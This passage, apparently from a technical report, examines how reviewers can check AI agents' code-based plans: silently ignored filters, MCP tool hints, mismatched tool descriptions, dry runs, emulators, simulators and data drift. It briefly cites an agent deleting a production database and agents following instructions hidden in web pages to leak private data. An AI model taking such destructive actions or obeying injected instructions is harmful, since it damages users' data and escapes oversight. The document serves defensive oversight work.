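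A script can also do less than its code suggests. Six of the 14 services that could be tested returned fewer records per page than the request asked for, without reporting an error. If a billing service did this, the invoice script would cancel only the first page of overdue invoices and then finish normally.

Dip and colleagues use two checks that a reviewer could ask for in a code-based plan. The first repeats the call with a different filter value. If `status="overdue"` and `status="paid"` both return 1,000 invoices, the service has probably ignored the filter. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in their tests.

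The second check uses arithmetic. If N is the number of invoices that the service reports, then

N(overdue) + N(not overdue) = N(all)

To check whether a service applied a filter for overdue invoices, a plan can count the overdue invoices and the rest in separate calls, then compare the sum with the total number of invoices. If 12 of 1,000 invoices are overdue, the counts are 12 + 988 = 1,000. If the service ignores the filter, both calls return 1,000 and the sum is 2,000. The check requires the service to support a "not" filter. Invoices with no status would make the check fail even if the filter worked, and so would a new invoice that arrived between calls. The check would still pass if the service wrongly counted disputed invoices as overdue, because every invoice would still fall into one of the two groups.

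How much a check helps depends on what happens after it fails. Dip and colleagues asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to count records on a test server they had set up to return wrong numbers. The models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of these runs. A warning that the count had failed a check reduced this to 11% for one version, but the other two still reported wrong counts in 54% and 63% of runs. When the software running the tools withheld the failed count, none of the three reported a wrong count in more than 1.4% of runs.

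This protection stops the agent from giving wrong answers but rarely helps it find the right ones. In the same test with seven openly available models, the agent usually ended by saying it couldn't determine the count.

The model usually doesn't see individual responses while a script runs, so a warning in one of them has no effect unless the code checks for it. A failed check therefore needs to stop the script.

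### When the filter selects records for a write

Li et al. and Dip et al. tested only calls that read data on real services. The claims below about writes are therefore inferences, but they go only slightly beyond those findings.

Suppose the billing service's term for an unpaid late invoice is "past_due", and it ignores any status it doesn't recognise. The first line of the invoice script requests `status="overdue"` and receives a normal-looking response containing all 4,000 invoices instead of 12. The loop then sends a cancellation request for each invoice and emails each customer. The service might refuse some cancellations, such as those of paid invoices, but it would have no way to tell that the rest were mistakes. Each successful cancellation would return an accurate success message, so only the first response would be misleading.

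The limit of 20 invoices suggested earlier would stop this run. A better check looks at the invoices themselves:

```python
for inv in overdue:
    if inv.amount_due <= 0 or inv.due_date >= today:
        raise RuntimeError("Unexpected invoice in the list")
```

If this loop comes before the first cancellation, a failed check stops the script before it changes anything. It tests the properties that matter to the company, whatever name the service gives them. The reviewer can confirm by reading the code that the check covers every invoice, as long as the response includes the amount and the due date. The check can't find overdue invoices missing from the list, and it relies on the service reporting those two fields correctly.

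A bulk operation does not allow this check. If the script called `billing.cancel_all(status="overdue")` and the service ignored the filter, the call could cancel every invoice that the credential allowed it to cancel. Services may well validate writes more strictly than searches, but neither study measured this. A reviewer who can't confirm how the service treats an unrecognised filter has good reason to ask for a script that lists the invoices, checks them and cancels each one separately.

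The same problem could affect the settings of a single write. If an agent misspelled the field that makes a new repository private, a server that ignored unknown fields would create the repository with the default visibility. The reviewer would see in the script that the agent intended the repository to be private, and the response could still indicate success.

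## What tool descriptions and declared properties tell a reviewer

A reviewer who can't read the handler can still read what its developers have declared about it. The declaration may be the HTTP method of a web request, a sentence describing a tool, or a few yes-or-no hints. These are quicker to check than server code, and a program can act on them. But their accuracy depends on the developers who wrote them, and the server may behave differently.

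### Safe methods in HTTP

Most web services communicate through HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Every HTTP request starts with a method, such as GET (fetch), POST (submit) or DELETE (remove). If a script calls a service directly, with a line such as `requests.get(address)`, the reviewer can see the method.

*rfc9110* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's current HTTP standard, classes GET and three less common methods as safe, which means essentially read-only. DELETE is not safe, but it is idempotent, because sending the same deletion twice has the same intended effect as sending it once.

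Both definitions describe what the client asks for, so a safe request can still change things on the server. Most servers write each request to a log, and a click on an advertisement, which sends a GET request, often charges the advertiser's account. The standard allows such effects because the client didn't request them and "cannot be held accountable" for them. In a mailing list discussion of the same wording in the previous version, Rose suggested that safety is defined this way because the client can't know what the server is doing.

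Calling a method safe means only that the caller hasn't asked for a change and doesn't expect any harm. For example, the IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft of a new method for searches, classes QUERY requests as safe for the resource they search but allows a server to create other resources while processing them.

### Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked the links. It used GET requests, which were supposed to only retrieve information under the HTTP standard of the time.

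Many web applications didn't follow the standard. Their "delete" buttons were ordinary links, so a GET request was enough to delete something. When a user opened a page in one of these applications, the accelerator could request the deletion links along with the rest. The requests went out under the user's login, so the server accepted them. Some applications asked for confirmation first, but the confirmation code ran in the browser when the user clicked a link, and the accelerator requested links without clicking them. The software company 37signals traced customers' complaints about disappearing pages to the accelerator and warned other developers.

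Users lost data because the applications had misinterpreted GET, even though Google's program had interpreted it correctly. An AI application that runs every "read-only" call without asking takes the same risk. Under the current standard, if an address such as `page?do=delete` triggers a deletion, the owner must block that action for safe methods, but a caller can't see whether the owner has done so.

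HTTP methods are even less informative for MCP tools, because MCP sends tool calls as POST requests. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, even a search for "otters" is a POST request, so its HTTP method doesn't distinguish it from a cancellation. MCP therefore has its own way to declare what a tool does.

### MCP's four hints

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The definitions and defaults below come from the MCP schema reference. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the MCP blog, suggests the uses in the last column.

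| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure |
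| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The read-only hint is defined more strictly than HTTP's "safe", because it covers what the tool does and not just what the caller requests.

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a billing server provides no hints, a client should assume that even `list_invoices` might destroy data. Hungerford and colleagues report that many servers provide no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

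With accurate hints, a reviewer could quickly sort the calls in the invoice script. `list_invoices` is read-only, `cancel_invoice` is probably destructive, and `send` and `create_repository` only add something. In a long plan, this would help them find the lines that need the most attention. But calls that only add something can also do harm. Nobody can take back an email that gives a customer wrong information, and a new public repository could expose the company's billing code without destroying anything.

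### The value of an untrusted hint

A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

This rule caused a dispute when the hints were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. Under the compromise in the specification, all annotations are hints, distrust is the default, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

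The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. Since a client already assumes the worst when a hint is missing, a server can change the client's assumptions only by making a tool look less risky, for example by marking it as read-only or not destructive. The operator of a malicious server has good reason to do this. So for a client that applies the defaults, an untrusted hint either repeats what the client already assumes or offers a reassurance the client can't rely on. Hungerford and colleagues agree about the read-only hint, since skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the client trusts the hint.

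They also say that many clients do have grounds to trust the hints. A company that runs its own MCP servers can base rules on their hints. A policy engine, a program that decides which calls to allow, can combine the hints with other evidence so that one wrong hint doesn't determine the decision. But they advise against using hints where a guarantee is necessary. To make sure that a tool can't send data to outsiders, they recommend network controls or a sandbox.

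These answers apply to different servers, so a client could follow both. But few clients distinguish between servers. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. In March 2026, no MCP client showed the hints in its approval prompts.

The specification has not changed on this point since then. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the changes in the July 2026 revision, and none concerns the hints. In April, an interest group set out to review the hints and the proposals for new ones, though it can only make recommendations. Its charter, from Model Context Protocol, leaves open whether hints should change from one call to the next and whether responses should carry them too.

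### Comparing descriptions with code

Honest developers can also describe a tool wrongly, for example by changing the code and forgetting to update the text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions and code disagree. They count a tool as inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is the set of effects the tool has on its environment. The claimed function must match the actual one. The claimed effects must include every actual effect, but may also include effects the tool doesn't have.

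Suppose a tool's description mentions only looking up the weather, so its set of claimed effects is empty. If the code also saves the city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the search to an analytics service, the tool has three actual effects. The tool is inconsistent because these aren't a subset of its claimed effects, even if its forecasts are right and the effects are harmless.

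Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. For each tool, their checker gathers the description, the main function and any functions in the same project that the main function calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code are consistent, and also asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers contradict each other, the model reviews the arguments on both sides and decides.

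Asking both questions matters because the model's answer depends on the wording. In a test on 400 human-labelled tools, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent tools when it was looking for consistency. When it was looking for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were actually consistent. The full method was right for 387 of the 400 tools (96.75%).

That accuracy may not carry over to the whole collection. Shi and colleagues chose 200 tools that the checker had labeled consistent and 200 that it had labeled inconsistent, but in the full collection it labeled far more tools consistent than inconsistent. It was wrong about 5 of the 200 "consistent" tools and 8 of the 200 "inconsistent" ones. At those rates, it would have missed roughly 380 inconsistent tools in the full collection and wrongly flagged about 76 consistent ones. The true number of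 inconsistent tools would then be about 2,200, compared with the 1,907 it reported.

Those 1,907 tools are 9.93% of the collection, or 11.2% if we exclude the 2,170 tools that had no description to check. Inconsistent tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35%. Just 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so a reviewer who finds one wrong description on a server has good reason to doubt the others.

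In about three-quarters of the cases, the main problem concerned what the tool does. Most often, the description claimed abilities that the code lacked, which may cause a plan to fail but doesn't necessarily cause damage. In the other 24.8%, about 470 tools or just under 3% of those with a description, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. One tool's description presented it as a local PDF converter, but its code uploaded the files to an outside service.

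A description that overstates what a tool does can also be dangerous if the overstated function is a safeguard. One tool submitted orders to an exchange called MAX. According to its description, a prompt would require the user's explicit approval before each order, but the code submitted each order immediately, without a prompt. The developer may have expected the application running the agent to ask, as the MCP specification recommends, but an application that approves calls automatically would not ask. A reviewer who read the description might approve a plan too readily, expecting someone would have another chance to stop the order.

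### When the source code is unavailable

Shi and colleagues could make this comparison because they had the source code. A reviewer usually doesn't have the code of a hosted service, such as a commercial billing system, so an inaccurate description looks the same as an accurate one. Some of the remedies Shi and colleagues suggest would move the check to someone with better access. For example, a marketplace could require evidence that a tool's code matches its description before listing the tool.

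Having the MCP server's code may not be enough either. Many MCP servers are thin programs that pass requests on to another company's service. The description of `cancel_invoice` could match such a program exactly, because the program only sends a cancellation request. The triggers and business rules that run afterwards are on the billing company's servers, where the checker can't read them. The reported rates therefore cover mismatches visible in the MCP server's code and could miss effects like the lowered clearance in World of Workflows.

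### What an accurate hint leaves out

Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, documentation for an MCP server toolkit, marks a `delete-user` tool as destructive and idempotent. Both hints may well be correct, but they don't show whether the tool also deletes the user's files and messages, or whether an administrator could restore the account. A tool that deletes a single draft email could have the same two hints.

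Four hints can't describe a tool in much detail, because they sort tools into at most ten groups. Read-only tools form two groups, open-world or not, and the three remaining hints divide all other tools into up to eight (2 × 2 × 2). If Railway's `volumeDelete` had such hints, they would be the same for an empty test volume as for the production database that PocketOS lost.

The hints also describe a tool as a whole, not a particular call. Cloudflare's MCP server, for example, runs whole scripts through a single tool. An accurate hint for that tool must be "destructive", because some scripts delete things. A plan that only listed a company's web domains would then get the same warning as one that deleted them, and a reviewer who sees the warning on every plan may soon ignore it. This is one reason to want hints that can change between calls.

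Developers don't all apply MCP's hints in the same way. StackOne's *mcp tool annotations* explains how the company, which connects AI agents to business software, generates hints automatically. StackOne marks an action as destructive if any of its effects is a deletion. MCP's definition is broader and covers every change except additions. Overwriting a customer's bank details destroys the old ones, but StackOne's rule apparently wouldn't flag it. StackOne also marks every action as open-world, so a reviewer can't use that hint to tell its tools apart.

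Some risks depend on which tools an agent combines, so a reviewer can't see them in any single tool's hints. Hungerford and colleagues cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three may follow instructions hidden in a web page or email and send private data to an attacker.

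A code-based plan can make the combination easier to judge, because it shows which results go into which calls. The invoice script reads private billing data and sends email, but a reader can see that each message contains only an invoice number and a fixed sentence. A customer can't change that by hiding instructions in a billing record, as long as the script runs as written and no model rewrites it.

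### Rules that appear in no declaration

An accurate description can still omit a rule that the business takes for granted. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent. A customer, Alice, asks it to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions require it to identify the user, and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither states that the reservation must belong to the user.

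Quan and colleagues built AgenTest to find such failures. It collects rules from an agent's instructions and tool definitions, then uses a language model's general knowledge to suggest unwritten rules. It turns each rule into a test with a starting situation, a request and a required or forbidden response. A simulated customer then talks to the agent, and the system checks the messages, tool calls and changes to the data. Two of the researchers reviewed every run before counting a violation.

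In tests, airline, retail and telecom agents from an existing benchmark broke 89 different rules with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. Of these, 45 with DeepSeek and 44 with Qwen appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool definitions. Such unwritten rules accounted for 8 of the 9 violations that involved acting on another user's data with DeepSeek, and 9 of 10 with Qwen.

The simulated customers were trying to provoke mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use. When the customers made the same requests straightforwardly, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 of the rules.

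A plan reviewer who relies on the same instructions and tool definitions will lack the same rules. A line such as `update_baggage(reservation="R7K2", bags=1)` could satisfy the tool's definition and still charge the wrong person. Checking the reservation afterwards might not help, because an extra bag is normal. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final data alone could not have revealed it.

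Quan and colleagues recommend building rules about ownership, permitted values and the order of calls into the tools, where ordinary code can enforce them. The airline's server could compare the reservation's owner with the customer making the request and refuse the change if they differ, regardless of what the agent understood. If a reviewer can't change the server, a script can make the same comparison before the write and stop if the names don't match.

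Someone first has to think of the rule. A language model can help, but only about 81% of the 222 rules in AgenTest's final set that came from the model's general knowledge were correct. Someone who knows the business would still need to check any rules that a reviewing program suggested this way.

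## Dry runs, previews and simulated services

A reviewer who can't tell from a script or a tool's description what a write would do may want a dry run, which is a request to check or predict a change without making it. Some dry runs go to the live service, which has the real data and permissions. Others use a copy of the service or a program that imitates it, so their results can be wrong where the copy or imitation differs from the live service.

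### Checks by the live service

Google's *Change validation*, a design guideline for web services, describes a field named `validate_only` that a caller can add to a request. The server then runs the same checks as for a real request, including permission checks, but doesn't carry out the request. It must return an error if it can tell that the real request would fail. Otherwise it returns what the real request would return, except for values that don't exist yet, such as a new record's identifier.

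A dry run that follows this guideline previews the response but not the new remote state. If the billing service offered one, a reviewer could check whether the credential permits cancelling invoice 1042 and whether the invoice can still be cancelled. The result might not include anything about the customer's balance or the accounting system, because the real response might not include them either.

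Some services check a request without previewing its result. Google's advertising API returns errors but no results for a request with `validate_only`. Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has a `DryRun` flag that mainly checks permissions. If the caller has the required permissions, EC2 returns an error named `DryRunOperation`, with a message that the request would have succeeded. The real request could still fail, for example because Amazon has no machine of the requested type available.

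A dry run in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, shows more of the result. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in missing fields, validates the request and passes it through admission controllers, which are programs that can change or reject it. The server then returns the finished object without storing it. A similar dry run of `create_repository` would show whether the repository would be public or private, which the invoice script leaves open.

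Admission controllers can have side effects. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document for dry runs, gives the example of quotas. The controller that enforces a quota subtracts from the available amount when a request arrives, so a dry run could use up some of the quota if the controller treated it as a real request. The design therefore lets built-in controllers check whether a request is a dry run. If a customer has added other controllers, Kubernetes refuses the dry run unless each one is declared to have no side effects during dry runs.

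Much of the work in Kubernetes starts only after the server has stored an object, which a dry run doesn't do. According to the Knative project, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, no programs start during a dry run and the server doesn't contact external systems. A request could therefore pass even if it named a container image that doesn't exist.

### Harmful requests that pass

Validation finds requests that the server would reject, but a server may also accept a harmful request. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, the volume existed and the token had access to it, so a dry run that checked only those two facts would have passed.

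A dry run also saves nothing, so it checks each call against the present state. In World of Workflows, assigning one asset to an employee lowered the employee's clearance, which they needed for the next asset. Both assignments would pass if a reviewer checked them separately. A dry run can also reject a call that would work in the real run. If a script creates a repository and then adds a file to it, a dry run of the second call fails because the repository doesn't exist yet.

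A dry-run setting may have no effect. Maia (2021), in *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service*, reported that calls still changed live data after `validate_only` was turned on. Maia had set it on the client object, the part of the program that manages the connection, but it belongs in each request. No error appeared, probably because Python usually lets a program set an attribute that nothing reads. Even when a dry-run field is in the request, a server that ignores unknown fields could ignore it if it doesn't recognize it. It is safer to try an unfamiliar dry-run option on a disposable record first.

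### Terraform's plan and apply

Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, predicts changes by comparing descriptions. A user writes a configuration that describes the cloud resources they want, such as servers, databases and repositories. Terraform keeps a state file, which is its own record of the objects it manages. The command `terraform plan` then works in four steps:

1. It reads the current settings of those objects from the live services.
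2. It compares them with the configuration.
3. It lists the objects it would create, change, replace or delete.
4. It saves the list to a file if the user asks for one.

The command `terraform apply` makes the changes. If the user gives it a saved plan, it carries out that plan instead of creating a new one.

The last line of the invoice script fits this approach, since it creates a lasting object. A shortened plan might look like this:

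```text
+ resource "github_repository" "billing" {
    + name       = "billing-archive"
    + html_url   = (known after apply)
    + visibility = (known after apply)
  }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The plan shows that Terraform would create one repository and delete nothing. The phrase "known after apply" marks values that the service will choose. This hardly matters for the web address, but the reviewer wanted to know the visibility. Setting the visibility in the configuration makes the plan show it.

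Terraform's plan can also show consequences that aren't obvious from the configuration. Some settings can't be changed on an existing object, so Terraform has to delete the object and create a new one. A small edit to a database's settings might therefore appear in the plan as a replacement, which lets the reviewer see that data could be lost.

But the plan covers only the objects and settings that Terraform manages. If it includes deleting a database, it doesn't list the customer records inside. Nor does it predict what a company's business rules will do after a change. The plan can also include a change that the service will reject. Suppose Terraform manages a private network on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, and someone has attached an internet gateway to it by hand. The plan could list the network for deletion without mentioning the gateway. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar,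 Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AWS won't delete a network that still contains an internet gateway. Terraform doesn't undo the changes it made before such an error, so the company could end up with only part of the plan carried out.

A saved plan can also go out of date. Terraform stores the version of the state file that the plan came from. If another Terraform run has updated the state file since then, `apply` stops with the error "Saved plan is stale." The user then has to make and review a new plan.

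This check doesn't cover changes that people make outside Terraform. If a colleague changes a server's settings on the provider's website, the state file stays the same and the saved plan still looks current. Terraform doesn't reread every object before applying a saved plan, so it might overwrite the colleague's change or fail partway through.

### Trial runs with a rollback

The owner of a database can preview a change by actually running it inside a transaction, which is a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. The owner starts the transaction, cancels the invoices, looks at the results and then rolls the transaction back, which restores the data.

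This can reveal effects that no one documented, because the database's own code runs. If a PostgreSQL trigger adjusts the customer's balance, the owner can see the new balance before the rollback removes it. The trial can still differ from a real run, because checks that the database postpones until the end of a transaction may never take place. PostgreSQL also doesn't return numbers it has taken from a sequence, a counter often used to number new records, so a trial can leave gaps. Other users may have to wait while the transaction holds locks on the records it changed.

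Rolling back a database transaction doesn't undo an email sent during it, because the mail server isn't part of the transaction. Once the mail server has accepted the message "We have cancelled invoice 1042," the rollback can restore the invoice but can't recall the message. The same is true of a webhook to an accounting firm or a charge through a payment company.

Some systems write each outgoing message to a database table, and a separate program sends it only after the transaction has succeeded. The owner can read the waiting messages before a rollback deletes them. This protects only messages that pass through the table, so a handler that contacts the mail server directly still sends a real email.

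Customers of an outside billing service usually can't roll back an API call, because each call normally completes its own transaction before the response arrives.

### Trial runs on a copy

The other option is to run the script on a copy of the whole system, which can run the same business rules as the original, including undocumented ones. For example, experiments in a sandbox revealed the hidden rule about equipment costs.

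A copy can also contain real email addresses, webhook addresses and credentials. Unless someone disconnects or replaces them, a test cancellation could send real messages to customers.

A mail-catching program can accept outgoing messages without delivering them, so that a reviewer can check their text and recipients. Catching the messages doesn't show how outside systems would respond to them. If the accounting firm's software reopens cancelled invoices when it receives a certain webhook, a copy of the billing system won't reveal this. The copy also goes out of date, so an invoice it lists as overdue may since have been paid.

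### Cloud emulators

An emulator is a program that imitates a service's interface and keeps its own simplified data. Developers can connect a script to one by changing an address, without changing the script's code. They use emulators mainly to test software without paying for cloud services or waiting for them.

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) compared two popular emulators with the real services: Azurite, Microsoft's emulator for Azure storage, and LocalStack, an independent company's emulator for AWS. They sent the same automatically generated calls to each emulator and its real counterpart, then compared the responses and some of the stored data. Of 255 operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently in at least one case, including 37 that the emulators' developers had certified as fully supported.

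Seven of the differences didn't appear in the response. For example, Azurite and Azure returned the same response to a request to restore a deleted storage container, but Azure brought back the old container with its contents, while Azurite created an empty one.

The emulators also often skipped authorization checks, so a successful test doesn't show that the script's credential would work. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes replacing AWS with LocalStack in a benchmark partly to avoid account-specific settings and restrictions. Avoiding them makes experiments easier to repeat, but whether a company's plan will work depends partly on its own settings and restrictions.

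Mazhar and colleagues also ran the test suites of ten software projects on emulators and real services. In five projects, 100 tests gave different results, and 96 of these passed on the emulator but failed in the cloud. One project accounted for 79, so the total is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. One cause was timing. Azure may still be deleting a container after it replies to the delete request, and it rejects requests to create another with the same name until the deletion finishes. The Azurite emulator deletes the container before replying, so a script that immediately recreates it works on the emulator but may fail on Azure.

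Emulators leave out other practical limits too. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) notes that Moto, another AWS emulator, doesn't imitate the real services' delays or rate limits. A loop that makes 340 calls might finish on Moto but stop halfway on AWS.

Emulators omit many operations. Bhatnagar and colleagues counted 731 operations in four AWS services, of which the emulator Moto covered 236, or about 32%. They propose having a language model write emulators from the cloud provider's documentation. In their prototype, the model describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's properties and the operations that can change them. Operations can have conditions, such as not letting a caller delete a public internet address while it is attached to a network interface.

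The state machines matched AWS's responses in 11 of 12 test sequences, while emulator code that the same model wrote directly from the documentation matched only 3. That code did not, for example, check for gateways before deleting a network. Twelve sequences are too few to estimate general accuracy, but the state machine structure seems to have helped the model include rules from the documentation.

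### Language models that imitate services

A language model can also answer each call without an emulator program. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, use this method at Apple to produce training data for agents. In one example, an agent has to remove every item over $20 from a shopping cart. The simulator generates a cart with a ribeye for $28.99 and a salmon for $24.50. After the agent removes both, the simulator returns the cart without them and with a lower total.

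Other checks make sure that simulated responses have the right format and agree with earlier ones. That is enough for practice, but the simulated cart doesn't belong to a real customer. Similarly, if a simulator invented 12 overdue invoices, a reviewer couldn't learn from them how many are in the company's account.

Simulators do better when they have the starting data. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave a simulator the same starting state as 20 programmed tools from an existing benchmark. It matched the correct result in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most errors involved the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after it checks the arguments. These were benchmark tools with defined behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a simulator could predict a commercial service's hidden rules.

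### Rules missing from the documentation

A simulator built only from documentation will lack any rule the documentation omits. Bhatnagar and colleagues accept this, and plan to run the same calls on the emulator and the real cloud, then correct the emulator where the results differ. Others supplement the documentation with source code, recorded traffic or access to live data.

Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured how much some of these additions help. A language model imitated 14 small services in 110 scenarios, many involving errors or unusual cases. Zhang counted a scenario as correct if the responses had the right status codes and structure and the values the calling program used were acceptable.

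| Information available to the simulator | Correct structure | Correct structure and values |
|---|---|---|
| The service's source code, the caller's code and a summary of past traffic | 98% | 92% |
| The caller's code and a summary of past traffic | 33% | 18% |
| The same, plus one example response for each operation | 77% | 40% |

One service declined any payment above $100. With the source code, the model could read this rule and decline a charge of $100.01. A conventional tool that replayed recorded traffic approved the charge because the recordings contained no declined payments. Such tools got at most 1% of scenarios completely right, but they were at a severe disadvantage because most recordings had no response bodies and the tests deliberately included cases missing from the traffic.

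More capable models couldn't make up for the missing information. Zhang gave two of them the 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without source code, and together they solved 11. Adding an example response produced the correct structure in 56 of the other 79. But the examples contained no real values, and the simulator still got the values wrong in most scenarios. An example can show that a payment response has a field named `authorised` without revealing the $100 limit.

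This supports the objection for hosted services whose code a reviewer can't read. Recorded traffic helps with the form of a response, and it can reveal a rule if someone has already triggered it. A full recording with real response values might do better than Zhang's examples, but it couldn't cover every untried case.

Access to live data can also help make a simulator more convincing. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated the tools used by the company's coding agent. A simulator that relied on a language model alone was unconvincing, so they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of that conversation, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

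Another model saw a real run and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. With the additions, it picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could barely tell the two apart. The test measured how real the simulation looked, not whether each response was correct. For example, a simulation could return a believable list of 12 invoices for an account that held 340.

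Read-only access could fix that error by letting the simulator fetch the real list. But it can't show what a cancellation would trigger, because the cancellation hasn't happened yet. To predict that, the simulator still needs the server's rules or examples of earlier cancellations.

### Testing several possible responses

A simulator can be useful even if it can't predict the actual response. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) runs the same test many times with different invented responses that fit a service's specification. Some are ordinary, while others contain server errors, timeouts or unusual combinations of values. This exposed 119 distinct internal server errors in ten test applications.

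A reviewer could use the same method to see what the invoice script does if the list is empty, an invoice has no email address or the seventh cancellation fails. As written, the script would probably stop at the seventh cancellation and never create the repository. The test would reveal this problem but would not show how likely such a failure is on the real service.

### The invoice script under each method

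The table applies only to services that offer the necessary features, and many don't. The local line that writes the email text needs no preview, but the text depends on the invoice numbers that the first call returns.

| Line | Validation by the live service | Comparison of current and planned settings | Trial with rollback or on a copy | Emulator or language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | Whether the request is valid; the list itself requires a real read | The current invoices, if the tool can read them | The real list in a transaction, or an older list on a copy | Invented or recorded invoices, unless it can read live data |
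| `text = ...` | Nothing | Nothing | The text for each invoice on the list | The text for each simulated invoice |
| `cancel_invoice` | Whether the service would accept each cancellation | The planned change of status, but not the effects that follow | Changes made by the billing system's own rules, but not by outside systems | A likely response, with hidden effects only if the simulator knows the rules |
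| `mail.send` | Whether the address and message have a valid form | Nothing, because sending an email is an action and not a lasting setting | The message, if a mail catcher intercepts it; otherwise a real email may go out | A simulated response without a real email |
| `create_repository` | The default visibility, if the service returns the finished object | One new repository, perhaps with its visibility unknown | Usually nothing, because GitHub runs on another company's servers | The visibility that the simulator expects, which may be wrong |

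The first and third columns of results give the best evidence about cancellations, but neither method shows the reviewer everything. Validation uses the current data but doesn't run the rules that follow a write, while a copy runs those rules on older data.

### Recording writes without sending them

A simpler method can give a reviewer a useful preview of the invoice script. The software that runs the script can make the read-only call for real and replace each write with a function that records the request. This produces a list of every invoice the script would cancel and every email it would send. The reviewer can look up the invoices, check the amounts and then have the billing service validate each cancellation.

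A dry run needs to record the actions it blocks. Tan and colleagues cite a user of the coding tool aider who wanted a patch to review, but adding the `--dry-run` option produced none. In ETAS, their proposed language, a dry run blocks the write but records the request, so the compiler can still check rules about it, for example that the script asks for approval before every write.

This method works well here because the script reads the list once and never uses the response to a write. If the script created a repository and needed the new identifier for its next call, the replacement function would have to invent one. If it listed the invoices again after cancelling them, the live service would return the same invoices as before. In either case, the rest of the run would be a simulation, with the usual weaknesses of one.

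The approved script would also fetch a new list when it ran, possibly with different invoices. The agent can avoid this by submitting the recorded calls as its plan, with 12 specific cancellations instead of a loop. The reviewer then approves the same requests that will go to the server. A customer could still pay one of those invoices before the plan runs, but with a precondition on each cancellation, the server could refuse to cancel a paid invoice.

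## Data that changes between review and execution

The 12 recorded cancellations were correct when the reviewer approved them. If a customer pays invoice 1042 at noon and the plan runs at three, the script will send the billing service a request to cancel a paid invoice. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a step relies on a fact that has changed since someone verified it.

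In the classic case, a program with wide permissions checks that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens that path. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one they aren't allowed to read, and the program opens that file for them.

Drift is any change in data, server code, permissions or environment between review and execution. Data changes most often, because other people keep using the billing system while the plan is waiting to run.

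### The wait for approval and the gaps between lines

Data can change during two intervals. The first begins when the reviewer looks at the data and ends when the script starts. It can last for hours, long enough for a saved Terraform plan to go stale. The second occurs while the script is running, between the line that reads a record and the line that acts on it.

Suppose the invoice script is approved at 9:00 and starts at 15:00. Its first line lists the overdue invoices again, so the script doesn't rely on data from the morning. But if there are 400 invoices, the last cancellation relies on a list more than two and a half minutes old. A plan with recorded identifiers doesn't list the invoices again, so every cancellation relies on data from 9:00.

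A delay in the second interval caused a large outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several programs that apply plans for routing connections to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Before applying a plan, each program checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. One program passed this check and then became unusually slow. While it was delayed, another program applied a much newer plan, which the slow program then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up process deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed all the network addresses for the service in that region. Customers couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB there for almost three hours. No AI agent was involved, but a script that checks something in its first line and acts on it much later has the same weakness.

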